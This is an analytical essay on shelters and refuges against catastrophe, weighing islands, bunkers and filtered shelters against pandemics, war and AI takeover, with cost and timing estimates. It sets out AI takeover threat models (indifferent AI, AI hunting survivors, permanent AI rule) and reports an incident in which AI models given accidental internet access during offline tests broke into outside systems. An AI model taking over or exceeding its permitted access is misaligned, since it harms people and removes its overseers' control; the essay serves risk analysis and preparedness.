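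A defended island with working farms has large advantages over a sealed habitat as a refuge from a disease that travels with people. Sunlight grows its food, and its air and water need no machinery. Its population of millions includes surgeons, engineers and farmers, and is large enough that inbreeding is no concern. These people already live there, so nobody has to recruit them or persuade them to stay.

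New Zealand's weak point as a refuge is its dependence on trade. It closed its only oil refinery in 2022 and now imports all the refined fuel that its tractors, trucks and fishing boats need. It also imports most of its medicines and machine parts. An island cut off for ten years would have to ration diesel for farming and gradually do without many machines. It could lose most of them and still feed people, whereas losing one ventilation system in a sealed habitat could be fatal.

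Distance offers much less protection when people aren't the carriers. Migrating birds brought H5N1 bird flu to South Georgia in 2023 and to the Antarctic mainland by early 2024, bypassing quarantine. Wind and birds might also spread a saturating pathogen, which could destroy the farms that make an island attractive. In that case, only a filtered or fully sealed building would offer protection. Patel and colleagues ask whether Arctic air would contain less of such a pathogen, but nobody has measured how much remoteness would help.

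A filtered shelter could also be built on a remote island. If an outbreak began elsewhere, the shelter's residents might have weeks or months to seal it. If border controls kept the disease off the island, they could come out to working farms and a surviving population of several million.

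## What different AI-driven catastrophes would demand of a refuge

A refuge from disease has to keep its doors shut until the outbreak ends. AI could contribute to such an outbreak, but also to a catastrophe that never ends, or one in which something outside is looking for survivors. A refuge that works well in one of these cases may be useless in another.

Public estimates of AI risk don't settle which catastrophe to prepare for. Evan Hubinger, who leads the alignment science team at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 percent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Others also count the collapse of civilization as "doom", as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes, and nobody has a scientific way to calculate the odds.

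*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies catastrophes that kill nearly everyone by who intends the killing: nobody, a state, another institution, a few individuals or AI itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) instead classifies outcomes as extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose all realistic influence over their future. A refuge's designers need to know whether anyone will come looking for it and what will be left outside. These two questions separate five main cases: an engineered pandemic, a war or infrastructure collapse, takeover by AI that is indifferent to people, takeover by AI that hunts survivors, and lasting AI rule over people who stay alive.

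### Pandemics and wars in which people use AI

People could use AI to design or spread a pathogen. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, the RAND scientist Michael Vermeer describes a three-person team's search for any way that AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change. The team judged a pandemic a plausible route, but to cause extinction, even an extremely lethal pathogen would have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. A refuge would be another of these communities and would be better prepared than most.

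AI's help could make a biological attack more likely, and it might change how long the refuge has to stay shut. An outbreak that spreads only between people usually ends within a year or two, but attackers who wanted to kill everyone might try again, so a lull in infections would not prove it was safe to leave. Farms and buildings would still be there, and islanders and other isolated people could help the refuge's residents rebuild. A refuge that isn't always occupied would also depend on early warning. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on government exercises built around a scenario called Viral Uplift, and lists better biological surveillance and warning systems among the capabilities it covers.

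War is the other familiar danger that AI could make worse. In one scenario from Critch and Tsimerman, governments program "red lines" into fleets of drones, each violation sets off a larger response, and the drones keep fighting while the people they were meant to defend die. Vermeer's team thinks that even if AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive the blasts, the fallout and the cold that followed.

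Infrastructure could also fail without a war. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, warns that shutting down power or networks to stop an AI could itself cause catastrophic damage. A refuge would need to feed its residents until farming and transport recovered, which might take a year or two after the grid collapsed and up to a decade after a nuclear war that dimmed the sun. Secrecy would mainly protect the refuge from hungry or armed people. Survivors outside, who would be far more numerous, would do most of the rebuilding.

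Autonomous weapons might keep fighting because nobody is left to order a ceasefire. They would still run out of fuel, ammunition and parts unless automated factories kept supplying them. A refuge stocked for ten years could plausibly outlast the weapons, but probably not if the factories kept running.

### An AI economy with no use for people

AI could also take over without any intent to harm people. In Critch and Tsimerman's unintentional scenario, machines become the main producers and consumers, and farmland becomes more valuable for solar panels than for crops. Food runs short, pollution that doesn't affect machines builds up, and most people starve.

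The speed of such an expansion matters a great deal to a refuge. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses American data on what each industry buys from the others to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year. Nearly all the energy it used would end up as heat. According to Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, human energy use now adds about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, a small amount beside the 2.7 watts from greenhouse gases. Their simple climate model gives the warming $\Delta T$ from a larger amount of waste heat $Q$:

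$$\frac{\Delta T}{T_0}=\left(1+\frac{4Q}{(1-A)\,S}\right)^{1/4}-1$$

Here $T_0$ is the present average temperature (288 kelvin, or 15 °C), $S$ the sunlight reaching the Earth (1,361 watts per square metre) and $A$ the share it reflects (about 0.3). Suppose energy use doubled every year along with output, and all of it came from nuclear reactors or other sources that add heat to the planet:

| Annual doublings | Waste heat (W/m²) | Eventual average temperature |
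|---|---|---|
| 0 (today) | 0.04 | 15 °C |
| 10 | 41 | 27 °C |
| 12 | 164 | 55 °C |
| 14 | 655 | 128 °C |

At the 1 percent annual growth that Balbi and Lingam consider, fourteen doublings would take nearly a thousand years. The oceans would delay the warming, and solar power would add much less heat, because panels mostly collect sunlight that the ground would have absorbed anyway. AI might also slow its expansion or move it into space. The table shows that people who wait underground for ten or twenty years could return to worse surface conditions than they left, but for these reasons it is not a forecast.

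Rock would protect a deep refuge from surface heat for a while, since warming at the surface takes roughly 80 years to spread down through 100 metres of rock. The residents would still have nowhere to go when their supplies ran out, so the refuge would have to last indefinitely and make its own lamps, pumps and electronics. Being out of the way of construction might matter more than being hidden.

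### Pursuit and permanent rule

A refuge would face harsher demands if an AI saw survivors as a threat or wanted them dead for some other reason. The refuge would have to stay hidden for as long as the AI lasted, which would be a bigger problem than supplying food and air. Its residents could not rebuild anything outside without revealing themselves.

A refuge would be of little use if AI ruled permanently but left people alive. Billions of people might have plenty of food and no way to regain control. Gruetzemacher expects irreversible losses of control to be "locked-in indefinitely", though they would vary in severity. Beckstead left totalitarian regimes out of his analysis because refuges could do little about them, and the same reasoning applies here. A small community might keep governing itself, but only if the AI tolerated or never noticed it. Unlike the survivors of a pandemic, its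 members would have no empty land to resettle.

These outcomes can overlap. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, suggests that an AI with a slight concern for people might boil the oceans and keep humans alive in a shelter. Its factories could supply all the spare parts that an ordinary refuge would lack, but the people inside would depend entirely on the AI's willingness to keep them alive.

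### The demands beside the record

| Catastrophe | How long the refuge must last | Whom it must hide from | Does the outside become habitable again? | Who could rebuild? | Closest measured performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic engineered with AI's help | 1–2 years, or decades if the pathogen persists outdoors | Infected or desperate people | Usually | Islanders, isolated peoples and refuge residents | 2 years in Biosphere 2, with added oxygen; about 2 years of closed borders in several Pacific states |
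| War or infrastructure collapse | 1–10 years | Armed or hungry people | Yes | Mostly survivors outside | 9 months without deliveries at the South Pole, with fuel for 11–14 |
| Takeover by indifferent AI | Indefinitely | Possibly nobody | Perhaps never | Refuge residents, if anyone | None: every habitat relied on outside industry |
| Takeover by AI that hunts survivors | As long as the AI lasts | The AI | Only if the AI fails | Nobody until then | None |
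| Lasting AI rule with people alive | No fixed time | Possibly nobody | It may never stop being habitable | People everywhere, if they regained control | Endurance is not the obstacle |

For pandemics and wars, a refuge would have to do what people have already done, but for longer. Existing shelters fall short mainly because they hold too few supplies. Beckstead reports that Switzerland's communal bunkers hold food for four and a half months and that other shelters generally hold no more than about a year's supply. One American builder advertises up to five years, but that figure comes from its marketing rather than from a test. Extra food is cheap enough to close much of this gap.

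A two-year closure provides very little evidence about whether people could stay in a refuge indefinitely, because two years is too short to establish a low failure rate and no crew has had to make a replacement for a worn-out microchip.

### Is runaway AI always overkill?

Beckstead briefly discusses runaway AI alongside alien invasion, and writes that such powerful hostile forces would probably have "little trouble destroying any survivors". To do so, an AI would have to be able to find the people in the refuge, be able to reach them, have a reason to kill them, and last long enough to do it. These conditions are not independent, because an AI that could defeat every government would probably be good at finding people too. If each were 90 percent likely, the chance of all four holding would therefore be higher than the 66 percent that independence would imply.

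Sienicki and Sienicki argue that because people are spread over the whole planet and depend on infrastructure to different degrees, a process that destroys governments and economies would still need some further mechanism to kill everyone who is left.

**Finding a refuge** would not be hard for an AI with access to ordinary records. Contractors, suppliers and regulators would have records of its construction and its hundreds of tonnes of supplies. Jebari's plan to replace 150 residents every year would also produce 1,500 former residents in a decade. A bunker for the US Congress, under a hotel in West Virginia, stayed secret for about thirty years until a journalist exposed it in the early 1990s, but nobody was searching for it with access to every government's files.

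A working refuge also gives off heat. Balbi and Lingam put the natural heat from radioactivity inside the Earth at about 0.074 watts per square metre. The 100 kilowatts from a refuge living on stored food would equal the natural flow through about 1.4 square kilometres of ground. Adding the lamps of a farm for 100 people would raise the total to the natural flow through about 12 square kilometres. A reactor would multiply these figures by three or four. A refuge that takes nothing from the surface needs more power, so it gives off more heat.

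Whether an AI could reach a refuge depends on what it controls. Vermeer's team concluded that an AI bent on extinction would need to control key physical systems and be able to keep operating after human society collapsed. An AI that ran in data centres staffed by people might disrupt the whole world but have no machines to send to a remote valley. The refuge would lose that protection once robots could do most physical work, which the AI Frontiers article argues would follow fairly easily from AI that can do most mental work. An AI would also not need to enter the refuge if the surface became uninhabitable. Vermeer's team found that ordinary global warming would leave some habitable places, but that a deliberate change to the atmosphere could leave none for centuries.

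Whether an AI would **have a reason** to kill people is the most disputed part. According to Lawfare's summary, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, expect it to pursue strange goals and have little use for people. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares compares people with horses, which survived the loss of their economic usefulness because some people like them. An AI that liked people in the same way would spare them, but Soares thinks nobody knows how to build one.

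Greenblatt finds it implausible that an AI takeover would almost certainly kill everyone. Keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and take less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually use, so even a very slight wish to spare them might be enough. He thinks there is about a 70 percent chance that an AI would have such a wish and that it would be enough. It might not be if the AI were very impatient, or if several AIs were racing one another and couldn't agree to slow down. He guesses that takeover would kill about half of all people and has about a 25 percent chance of causing human extinction. One reader who accepts the outline of the argument puts the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 percent, and none of these probabilities is based on data.

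*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues on economic grounds that a misaligned AI far stronger than humanity would not necessarily cause a catastrophe, because the outcome also depends on whether the AI has rivals and a long-term stake in humanity's future. If an AI spares people because it benefits from their work, that motive offers little protection to a sealed refuge, which produces nothing for anyone outside.

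An indifferent AI might decide that a hundred people in a mine aren't worth the effort of finding. This is the best reply to Beckstead's point about motive, but it has two weaknesses. First, a refuge exists to restore human civilization, and one with engineers, a reactor and a technical library is more of a potential rival than a fishing village. Second, an AI that has no reason to kill the people in a refuge will often have no reason to kill people elsewhere. If billions survive in the open, the refuge has spared its residents some danger, but it wasn't what prevented extinction.

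Greenblatt roughly guesses that about 15 percentage points of his extinction risk come from industrial expansion, 4 from AI whose goals include people's deaths, and about 4 from killing that helps an AI gain or keep power. In the last case, which is less than a fifth of the total, an AI might stop once no serious threat was left, so a refuge it had overlooked could make the difference. In the other cases, the surface is gone or the AI has a lasting reason to keep looking for survivors.

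An AI that had its own industry would easily last long enough to find a refuge. The Existential Risk Observatory, replying to Vermeer's team, points out that an AI in permanent control could take billions of years to carry out its plans. A refuge has to avoid discovery every year, so even a small annual risk adds up. If the chance of discovery were 5 percent a year, a refuge would have a 60 percent chance of staying hidden for ten years and a 21 percent chance of staying hidden for thirty.

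An AI that killed most people before it had its own industry would face the same shortage of chips and spare parts as the refuge, with far more machinery to maintain. Data-centre operators usually replace their servers after five or six years, and power grids need constant maintenance. A group with ten years of food might therefore outlast the AI. This is probably the strongest case for a refuge against AI takeover, but it requires an AI capable enough to kill nearly everyone and reckless enough to do so while it still depends on them.

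### Failed and partial takeovers

Greenblatt notes that a failed AI takeover attempt might still kill many people, for example through a pandemic, and that this becomes more likely if many different AIs are out of control. A refuge would then need the same things as in an ordinary pandemic or war: a year or more of supplies, clean air and protection from other people. A refuge built for those dangers would need few changes, and it would be useful even if no one learned that an AI had started the crisis.

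The same preparations might help a group survive the fighting before a successful takeover. Greenblatt guesses that if industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, the takeover itself kills about a quarter of people on average. People in a refuge might have better odds, which is part of the appeal of private bunkers. But in most of these cases humanity would survive without the refuge, and the refuge's residents would come out into a world that AI controlled.

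Deciding when to come out would be harder than after a natural disaster. Residents can test the air for radiation or measure whether sunlight has returned, but they would have no instrument to detect whether an AI has lost control for good. They would depend on messages from outside, which an AI might have written. The people who defeated the AI would also have to prevent another attempt, and a group of 100 in hiding could do little to help.

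### Turchin's narrow band

Alexey Turchin, a researcher on catastrophic risk who favours converting old nuclear submarines into refuges, reaches a similar conclusion to Beckstead's by different reasoning. He argues that a refuge helps only in disasters that people could survive inside it but not outside. In his example, people would survive an asteroid less than a kilometre across without special shelter, and no known shelter would save them from one more than 20 kilometres across. He thinks no refuge would protect people from hostile superintelligent AI. But his list of disasters in which a refuge could help is longer than Beckstead's, and includes several pandemics at once and wars fought by large numbers of drones with limited intelligence.

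The band isn't necessarily narrow. If severity followed the power law that Hanson used for wars, with an exponent of 0.41, a refuge that could withstand disasters ten times as severe as ordinary places can would cover

$$1-10^{-0.41}\approx 61\%$$

of the disasters that were too much for those places. If it could withstand only twice the severity, it would cover 25 percent. Nearly all asteroids wider than one kilometre are also smaller than 20.

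A hostile AI differs from an asteroid, which does its damage and stops. An AI that wanted everyone dead could see that people had survived and try something else, so few of its attacks would end just short of what the refuge could withstand. Turchin's division therefore seems right for AI: a refuge can help against dangerous tools, including very capable ones, but can do little against an opponent that adapts and persists. A refuge's value is uncertain in the cases between these, where the AI is indifferent, poorly supplied or only partly successful.

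### Controls that depend on the outside

A refuge could survive the catastrophe outside and still fail because its equipment relied on a distant computer. Modern pumps, generators and ventilation systems use electronic controllers, some of which need software updates, remote diagnosis by the manufacturer or regular licence checks. If a war took down the network, a controller that couldn't complete its licence check might not start, even if no hostile AI was involved.

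*Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) makes the same point about settlements in space. The value of such a settlement as insurance depends on $q$, the chance that it carries on after everyone on Earth has died. If that catastrophe has probability $P(E)$, the settlement reduces the risk of losing everyone by

$$P(E)\times q$$

A settlement that keeps importing controllers, medicines, fuel or the services that check its equipment can have a low $q$, however well it runs in normal times. The formula also applies to a refuge on Earth, where a lorry can deliver a new controller the next day, so people may not notice the dependence until deliveries stop.

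If AI systems are causing the catastrophe, they could use any network connection to get into a refuge's systems. Designers might assume that a refuge is offline without having checked. In September 2026 Anthropic reported, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, that a configuration error had given AI models internet access during tests that were supposed to be offline, and that the models had broken into real outside systems. A refuge might contain a hundred controllers from dozens of suppliers. If each independently had a 1 percent chance of having an undocumented connection, the chance that at least one had such a connection would be about 63 percent.

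Designers can reduce this risk by choosing simple equipment, removing network hardware and storing the software, manuals and tools needed to repair everything on site. They can also run the refuge for months with every outside connection physically removed, which would expose many hidden dependencies. Hand-operated valves and plain gauges would let the crew keep air and water moving if the electronics failed, though this would take more labour.

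Cutting every link would also deprive residents of the kind of outside advice that Antarctic crews have relied on in emergencies. An AI model running on the refuge's own computers could replace some of that advice, and might be very valuable to a group with one surgeon and two engineers. Residents would have little reason to refuse its help after a pandemic, but after an AI takeover they would have to decide whether to trust a system of the same general kind as the one they were hiding from.

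## Refuges as a strategy: cost, timing and effect on prevention

A new refuge has to add something to the shelters, submarines and isolated communities that already exist, and it has to be ready before the catastrophe.

### Refuges that already exist

Some newer counts of these accidental refuges are higher than those Beckstead used. The Swiss government now lists about 370,000 shelters with roughly nine million places, enough for nearly the whole population. A 1978 law requires owners of residential buildings to provide a shelter or pay a fee. In 2025 the advocacy organisation Survival International counted 196 uncontacted peoples and groups, whereas Beckstead cited over 100.

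| Place | Who is inside when disaster strikes | Likely endurance | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss shelters | Almost nobody | Weeks to months | Food, long-term power |
| Government bunkers | A small staff | Mostly secret | Places for families, time to get in |
| Nuclear submarines at sea | Crews of over 100 | About 90 days | Food, women |
| Private shelters | Almost nobody | Usually up to a year | Time to get in, a group that knows one another |
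| Uncontacted peoples | Whole communities | Indefinite | Immunity to common diseases, industrial skills |

At least nine countries have bunkers meant to keep their governments running. Leaders might get too little warning of a missile attack to reach the bunkers. In a pandemic they would have time, but could carry the disease in with them.

A submarine on patrol is already sealed and hidden, and its reactor can power the production of air and water for years, but its crew would have to surface for food within months. The US Navy admitted women to its submarines only in 2011, and most crews are still largely male.

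Uncontacted peoples are the strongest evidence against the need for a new refuge. They have children and elders, and they feed themselves without deliveries. But a disease that reached them could be devastating, and they might never rebuild an industrial society. Beckstead mentions the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who argues that industry depended on an unusual set of cultural practices in Europe and might never have arisen without them. If so, a refuge full of engineers and teachers could matter even if other people survived. Beckstead considers this perhaps the most plausible way for a refuge to make a difference after intense destruction, but adds that its residents might not rebuild industry either.

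A new refuge would mainly add a balanced group of people who are already inside, with several years of food and the skills to restart some technology. Stocking existing shelters would close most of the food gap more cheaply. A year of dry staples for all nine million places in Swiss shelters would weigh about 2.3 million tonnes. At a dollar per kilogram, that would cost about 2.3 billion dollars, or 257 dollars a person.

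### A worked estimate

The amount by which a refuge lowers the risk that humanity never recovers is

$$V = p \times r \times u$$

Here $p$ is the chance of a catastrophe severe enough to make a refuge relevant, $r$ the chance that the refuge's residents survive it and rebuild, and $u$ the chance that nobody else would have. The numbers below are assumptions for a single refuge over thirty years:

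| Catastrophe | $p$ | $r$ | $u$ | $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse after a war or ordinary pandemic | 2% | 30% | 0.1% | 0.0006% |
| Pathogen that fills the outdoor air | 0.1% | 10% | 50% | 0.005% |

Together they come to 0.0056 percent, or about one in 18,000. In this example, collapse is twenty times as likely as the pathogen but contributes only a tenth of the total, because hundreds of thousands of other survivors would probably recover without help.

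The most important factor is therefore $u$, which differs by a factor of 500 between the two rows and which engineers can hardly change. In a collapse, even a perfect refuge would be only about three times as valuable as the one assumed here. Better engineering could make a refuge against the pathogen up to ten times as valuable, so testing filters and airlocks is most useful for that scenario.

Building several refuges also helps if they fail independently. If ten refuges each have a 10 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 65 percent. A design error common to all ten would remove much of that benefit.

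A hostile AI takeover is harder to put into the formula. Suppose $p$ is 10 percent and nobody outside would recover. If the refuge has one chance in 10,000 of outlasting the AI, this case is worth more than the whole collapse row, but at one chance in a million it is worth almost nothing. No experiment could tell those two chances apart, so a large estimated benefit against AI takeover would reflect little more than a guess about the refuge's odds.

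The same assumptions illustrate Beckstead's point about cost. If a refuge for 100 people costs 200 million dollars, it saves an average of 0.6 lives among its residents, or about 330 million dollars per life. The more important comparison is with prevention. If the total risk of extinction over the thirty years were 5 percent, spending the 200 million dollars on prevention would be better as long as it cut that risk by more than about one part in 900.

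### What the money buys

| Project | Approximate cost | Places | Cost per place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosphere 2 | $150–200 million | 8 | $19–25 million |
| Present South Pole station | $150 million | 150 | $1 million |
| Aerie, a luxury bunker club | $300 million for its first site | Varies | Up to $20 million per residence |
| Low-cost filtered shelter | $46,000 in materials | 6 | $7,700 |

The higher figure for Biosphere 2 probably includes some running costs. Both figures are in roughly 1991 dollars, which were worth more than twice as much as today's. The figures for Aerie come from Fox News, and the prices of its planned residences reflect comfort as well as protection.

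Biosphere 2 renewed most of its own food and water, while the filtered shelter provides only clean air and its occupants live on stored supplies. Still, $300 million would buy the materials for enough filtered shelters to house about 39,000 people. Since even the best of these designs has not been tested as a whole, a sensible buyer would spend the first few million dollars on prototypes.

Keeping the refuge occupied may also cost more than building it. If a government paid each of Jebari's 150 residents 80,000 dollars a year, wages alone would come to 12 million a year, or 360 million over thirty years. Drafting people would only shift part of this cost onto the residents. Similarly, supporting the American Antarctic programme's three stations costs well over 200 million dollars a year, more than it cost to build the present South Pole station.

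### Three years or thirty

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years (Forbes Australia, *'Sock puppets'*). Jacob Coxon, a developer who left Anthropic, wrote that AI's own developers think it "could kill us all" before the end of the 2020s, according to The Korea Daily's *AI developers resigning* (2026). *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some important employees still at the company have openly backed a similar warning.

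These are judgements, and neither Christiano's "high risk" nor Coxon's "could" is a probability. They are still a problem for anyone planning a large refuge. Biosphere 2 took about seven years from the founding of its company to the closing of its doors, and NSF's present South Pole station took about nine to build. If the chance of catastrophe is $h$ in each year, the chance that it arrives before a project of $L$ years is ready is

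$$1-(1-h)^L$$

| Yearly chance of catastrophe | 1 year (filtered shelter in an existing building) | 7 years (a project like Biosphere 2) | 17 years (the same, with a ten-year trial) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 13% | 29% |
| 10% | 10% | 52% | 83% |
| 20% | 20% | 79% | 98% |

If the risk of a catastrophe is 10 percent a year, the chance of one within three years is 27 percent. At 20 percent a year, it is 49 percent. For anyone who expects risks this high, stored food and filters in an existing building are a better choice than a new sealed habitat. Someone who expects a risk of 2 percent a year has time to test a sealed habitat properly.

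Short-timeline forecasts also weaken the case for a refuge because Christiano was warning of AI takeover, where a refuge helps least. A refuge could plausibly help with a pandemic or war that AI makes more likely along the way, but those forecasts don't include a probability for either.

Even a simple product, a filtered shelter, took at least two years to go from project launch to advance orders. The project that became Fonix, the company selling the shelters, published *Bioweapons shelter project launch* to recruit a team. The post put the possible cost of a refuge in the hundreds of millions of dollars. A May 2023 note added to *Fønix*, a copy of the same post, describes the text as outdated because the project had changed considerably. By 2025 the company was taking advance orders for a much smaller product.

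### Tents, bunkers and an island

Ulrik Horn, a Stockholm entrepreneur who worries that AI could speed up research on mirror life, founded Fonix. Rob Price of Business Insider described the company in a 2025 report on how people in the AI industry were preparing for upheaval. Fonix charges 39,000 dollars for a ready-made shelter, according to *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光* (不懂经, 2026), which reprints the report in Chinese.

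Price also interviewed an AI safety researcher, under the pseudonym Henry, who thought there was about a 50 percent chance that AI would threaten all human life within a few years. Henry was planning a pressurised tent with several filters and three years of food for less than 10,000 dollars. That figure is plausible, since three years of dry staples for four people would cost about 3,100 dollars in bulk. Henry later decided to buy land in California and build something more permanent.

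The bunker plans of technology executives are better known, but the evidence for them varies. Fortune (2025), citing Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, reports that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told staff in 2023, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI" (artificial general intelligence). He added that entering it would be optional. Sutskever expected governments to want the technology so badly that the scientists would need protection from other people. There is no public sign that OpenAI built the bunker.

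Harrison Dupré (2025), in *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society*, cites the original reports of other cases. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that he had guns, gold, antibiotics, gas masks and land in Big Sur, California. *Wired* reported in 2023 that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, was building an underground space of about 460 square metres in Hawaii. Zuckerberg called it a "little shelter" and denied that it was a doomsday bunker. Altman gave his list years before ChatGPT was released, and storing antibiotics and batteries is not a preparation specific to AI.

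The most ambitious proposal was to buy Nauru, a Pacific island state of about 12,000 people. It became public in July 2023, when the bankruptcy estate of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX sued the exchange's former executives in Delaware. Schwartz (2023), in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s brother included on FTX Foundation memo about buying an island*, reports that the complaint cites a memo exchanged between Gabriel Bankman-Fried, the founder's brother, and an officer of FTX's charitable foundation. The memo proposed building a bunker on Nauru for an event in which "50%-99.99% of people die", to ensure the survival of most effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and time. It also suggested a laboratory for human genetic enhancement.

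A lawyer for Gabriel Bankman-Fried said that his client had only received a link to the memo, had not written or requested it, and had taken no part in any plan to buy the island. The complaint is an accusation by a party seeking money, and it doesn't show that anyone at FTX tried to carry out the idea.

The plan for a bunker on Nauru would, by its own figures, have done little to prevent extinction. If 99.99 percent of people died, about 800,000 would remain, so the bunker would mostly have affected which people survived. Nauru is also a poor site because phosphate mining has stripped most of the island, it imports nearly all its food, and its residents would need a share of the bunker's supplies.

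Reports from 2026 about Anthropic staff are less clear. The Korea Daily, drawing partly on the *Wall Street Journal*, writes that some employees were scouting remote properties for private refuges. Vesti.az's *В Anthropic обсуждали убежище на случай ИИ-катастрофы* (2026) gives a weaker version of the *Journal*'s reporting, in which early employees seriously discussed buying land in remote parts of the United States but did not buy any. Neither account names a buyer or a property, so the weaker version is safer to rely on.

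### Could refuges make a catastrophe more likely?

Douglas Rushkoff, who writes about technology and has advised wealthy men about their bunkers, thinks escape plans encourage the behaviour that makes them seem necessary. In *Step this way and escape the apocalypse* he compares his clients to people who want a car fast enough "to escape from its own exhaust".

A simple model shows how large the effect on incentives could be. Suppose a developer gains $G$ from a risky project and would lose $L$ in a catastrophe, but has a shelter that works with probability $s$. If the developer cares only about personal gain and loss, the highest risk of catastrophe worth taking is about

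$$p_{max}=\frac{G}{L\,(1-s)}$$

A shelter with a 20 percent chance of working raises the risk a developer will accept by a quarter, and one with a 50 percent chance doubles it. Against AI takeover, the true chance of a shelter working, $s$, is probably close to zero, so having one would barely change a well-informed developer's decision. But the decision depends on how safe the developer feels, and advertising for luxury bunkers encourages buyers to feel safer than they are.

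Nobody has measured whether refuges make people less careful about preventing disasters. Research on seat belts offers some reassurance. In 2003, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that American seat-belt laws reduced deaths, with little evidence that drivers took more risks in return. But reckless drivers are usually among the people hurt, whereas if an AI executive had a bunker, other people would suffer nearly all the harm. The objection therefore applies much more to private bunkers for people who build AI than to a public refuge whose residents have no influence over the risk.

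**Unfair access** is easiest to see in the prices, since few people can pay 20 million dollars, or even 39,000. The Nauru memo reserved survival for members of one movement. Sellers also profit from alarm, and Holistic News' *Are They Warning Us, or Selling Fear?* raises this conflict of interest in the new shelter business. One reply to the objection about access is that a refuge exists for later generations, so it matters more that somebody survives than who does. That reply supports Jebari's lottery better than a members' club, whose residents may be too old to have children. A rich country can also offer nearly everybody a basic place by law, as Switzerland does.

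Some people who favour shelters also worry that they would divert money from prevention. *A mirror bio shelter might cost as little as USD10 000* describes shelters as "a desperate, last-minute effort". Beckstead suspects that refuges would do less good than ordinary work on biosecurity and nuclear security, wider stocks of food and skills, or trials of ways to expand food production quickly after a disaster. He doesn't lay out the case for this, but the estimate above supports his view for an expensive refuge, which would have to cut the total risk by more than one part in 900 to do better.

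*The four pillars* argues that preventing the worst pandemics should come first, but that a backup is still prudent in case prevention fails. Not all of the effort could move to prevention anyway. In *Last Line of Defense*, a shelter designer writes that they feel conflicted about preparing for disaster, but that their skills suit shelters much better than prevention. Both arguments justify a modest programme of prototypes more easily than a refuge costing hundreds of millions.

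The opposite claim is that visible shelters could prevent an attack. An attacker who expects to fail has less reason to try, which strategists call deterrence by denial. This could work against a state that wants to cripple a rival, if the rival had protected enough essential workers to keep power and food supplies going. It might also discourage someone who wants to kill every human being. But a refuge for 100 people would do little to deter a terrorist group that would be satisfied with a million deaths.

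Protective measures can also look like preparation for an attack. During the Cold War, some analysts argued that a country with good shelters might feel freer to strike first. A government that suddenly bought millions of masks and filters could similarly be suspected of planning a biological attack. Announcing the purchase early and offering the designs to other countries would reduce that suspicion.

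Deterrence also depends on publicity, which conflicts with the secrecy that Baum and colleagues want for a refuge. A government could publish how many people it can protect without revealing where, but contractors and former residents would know the location.
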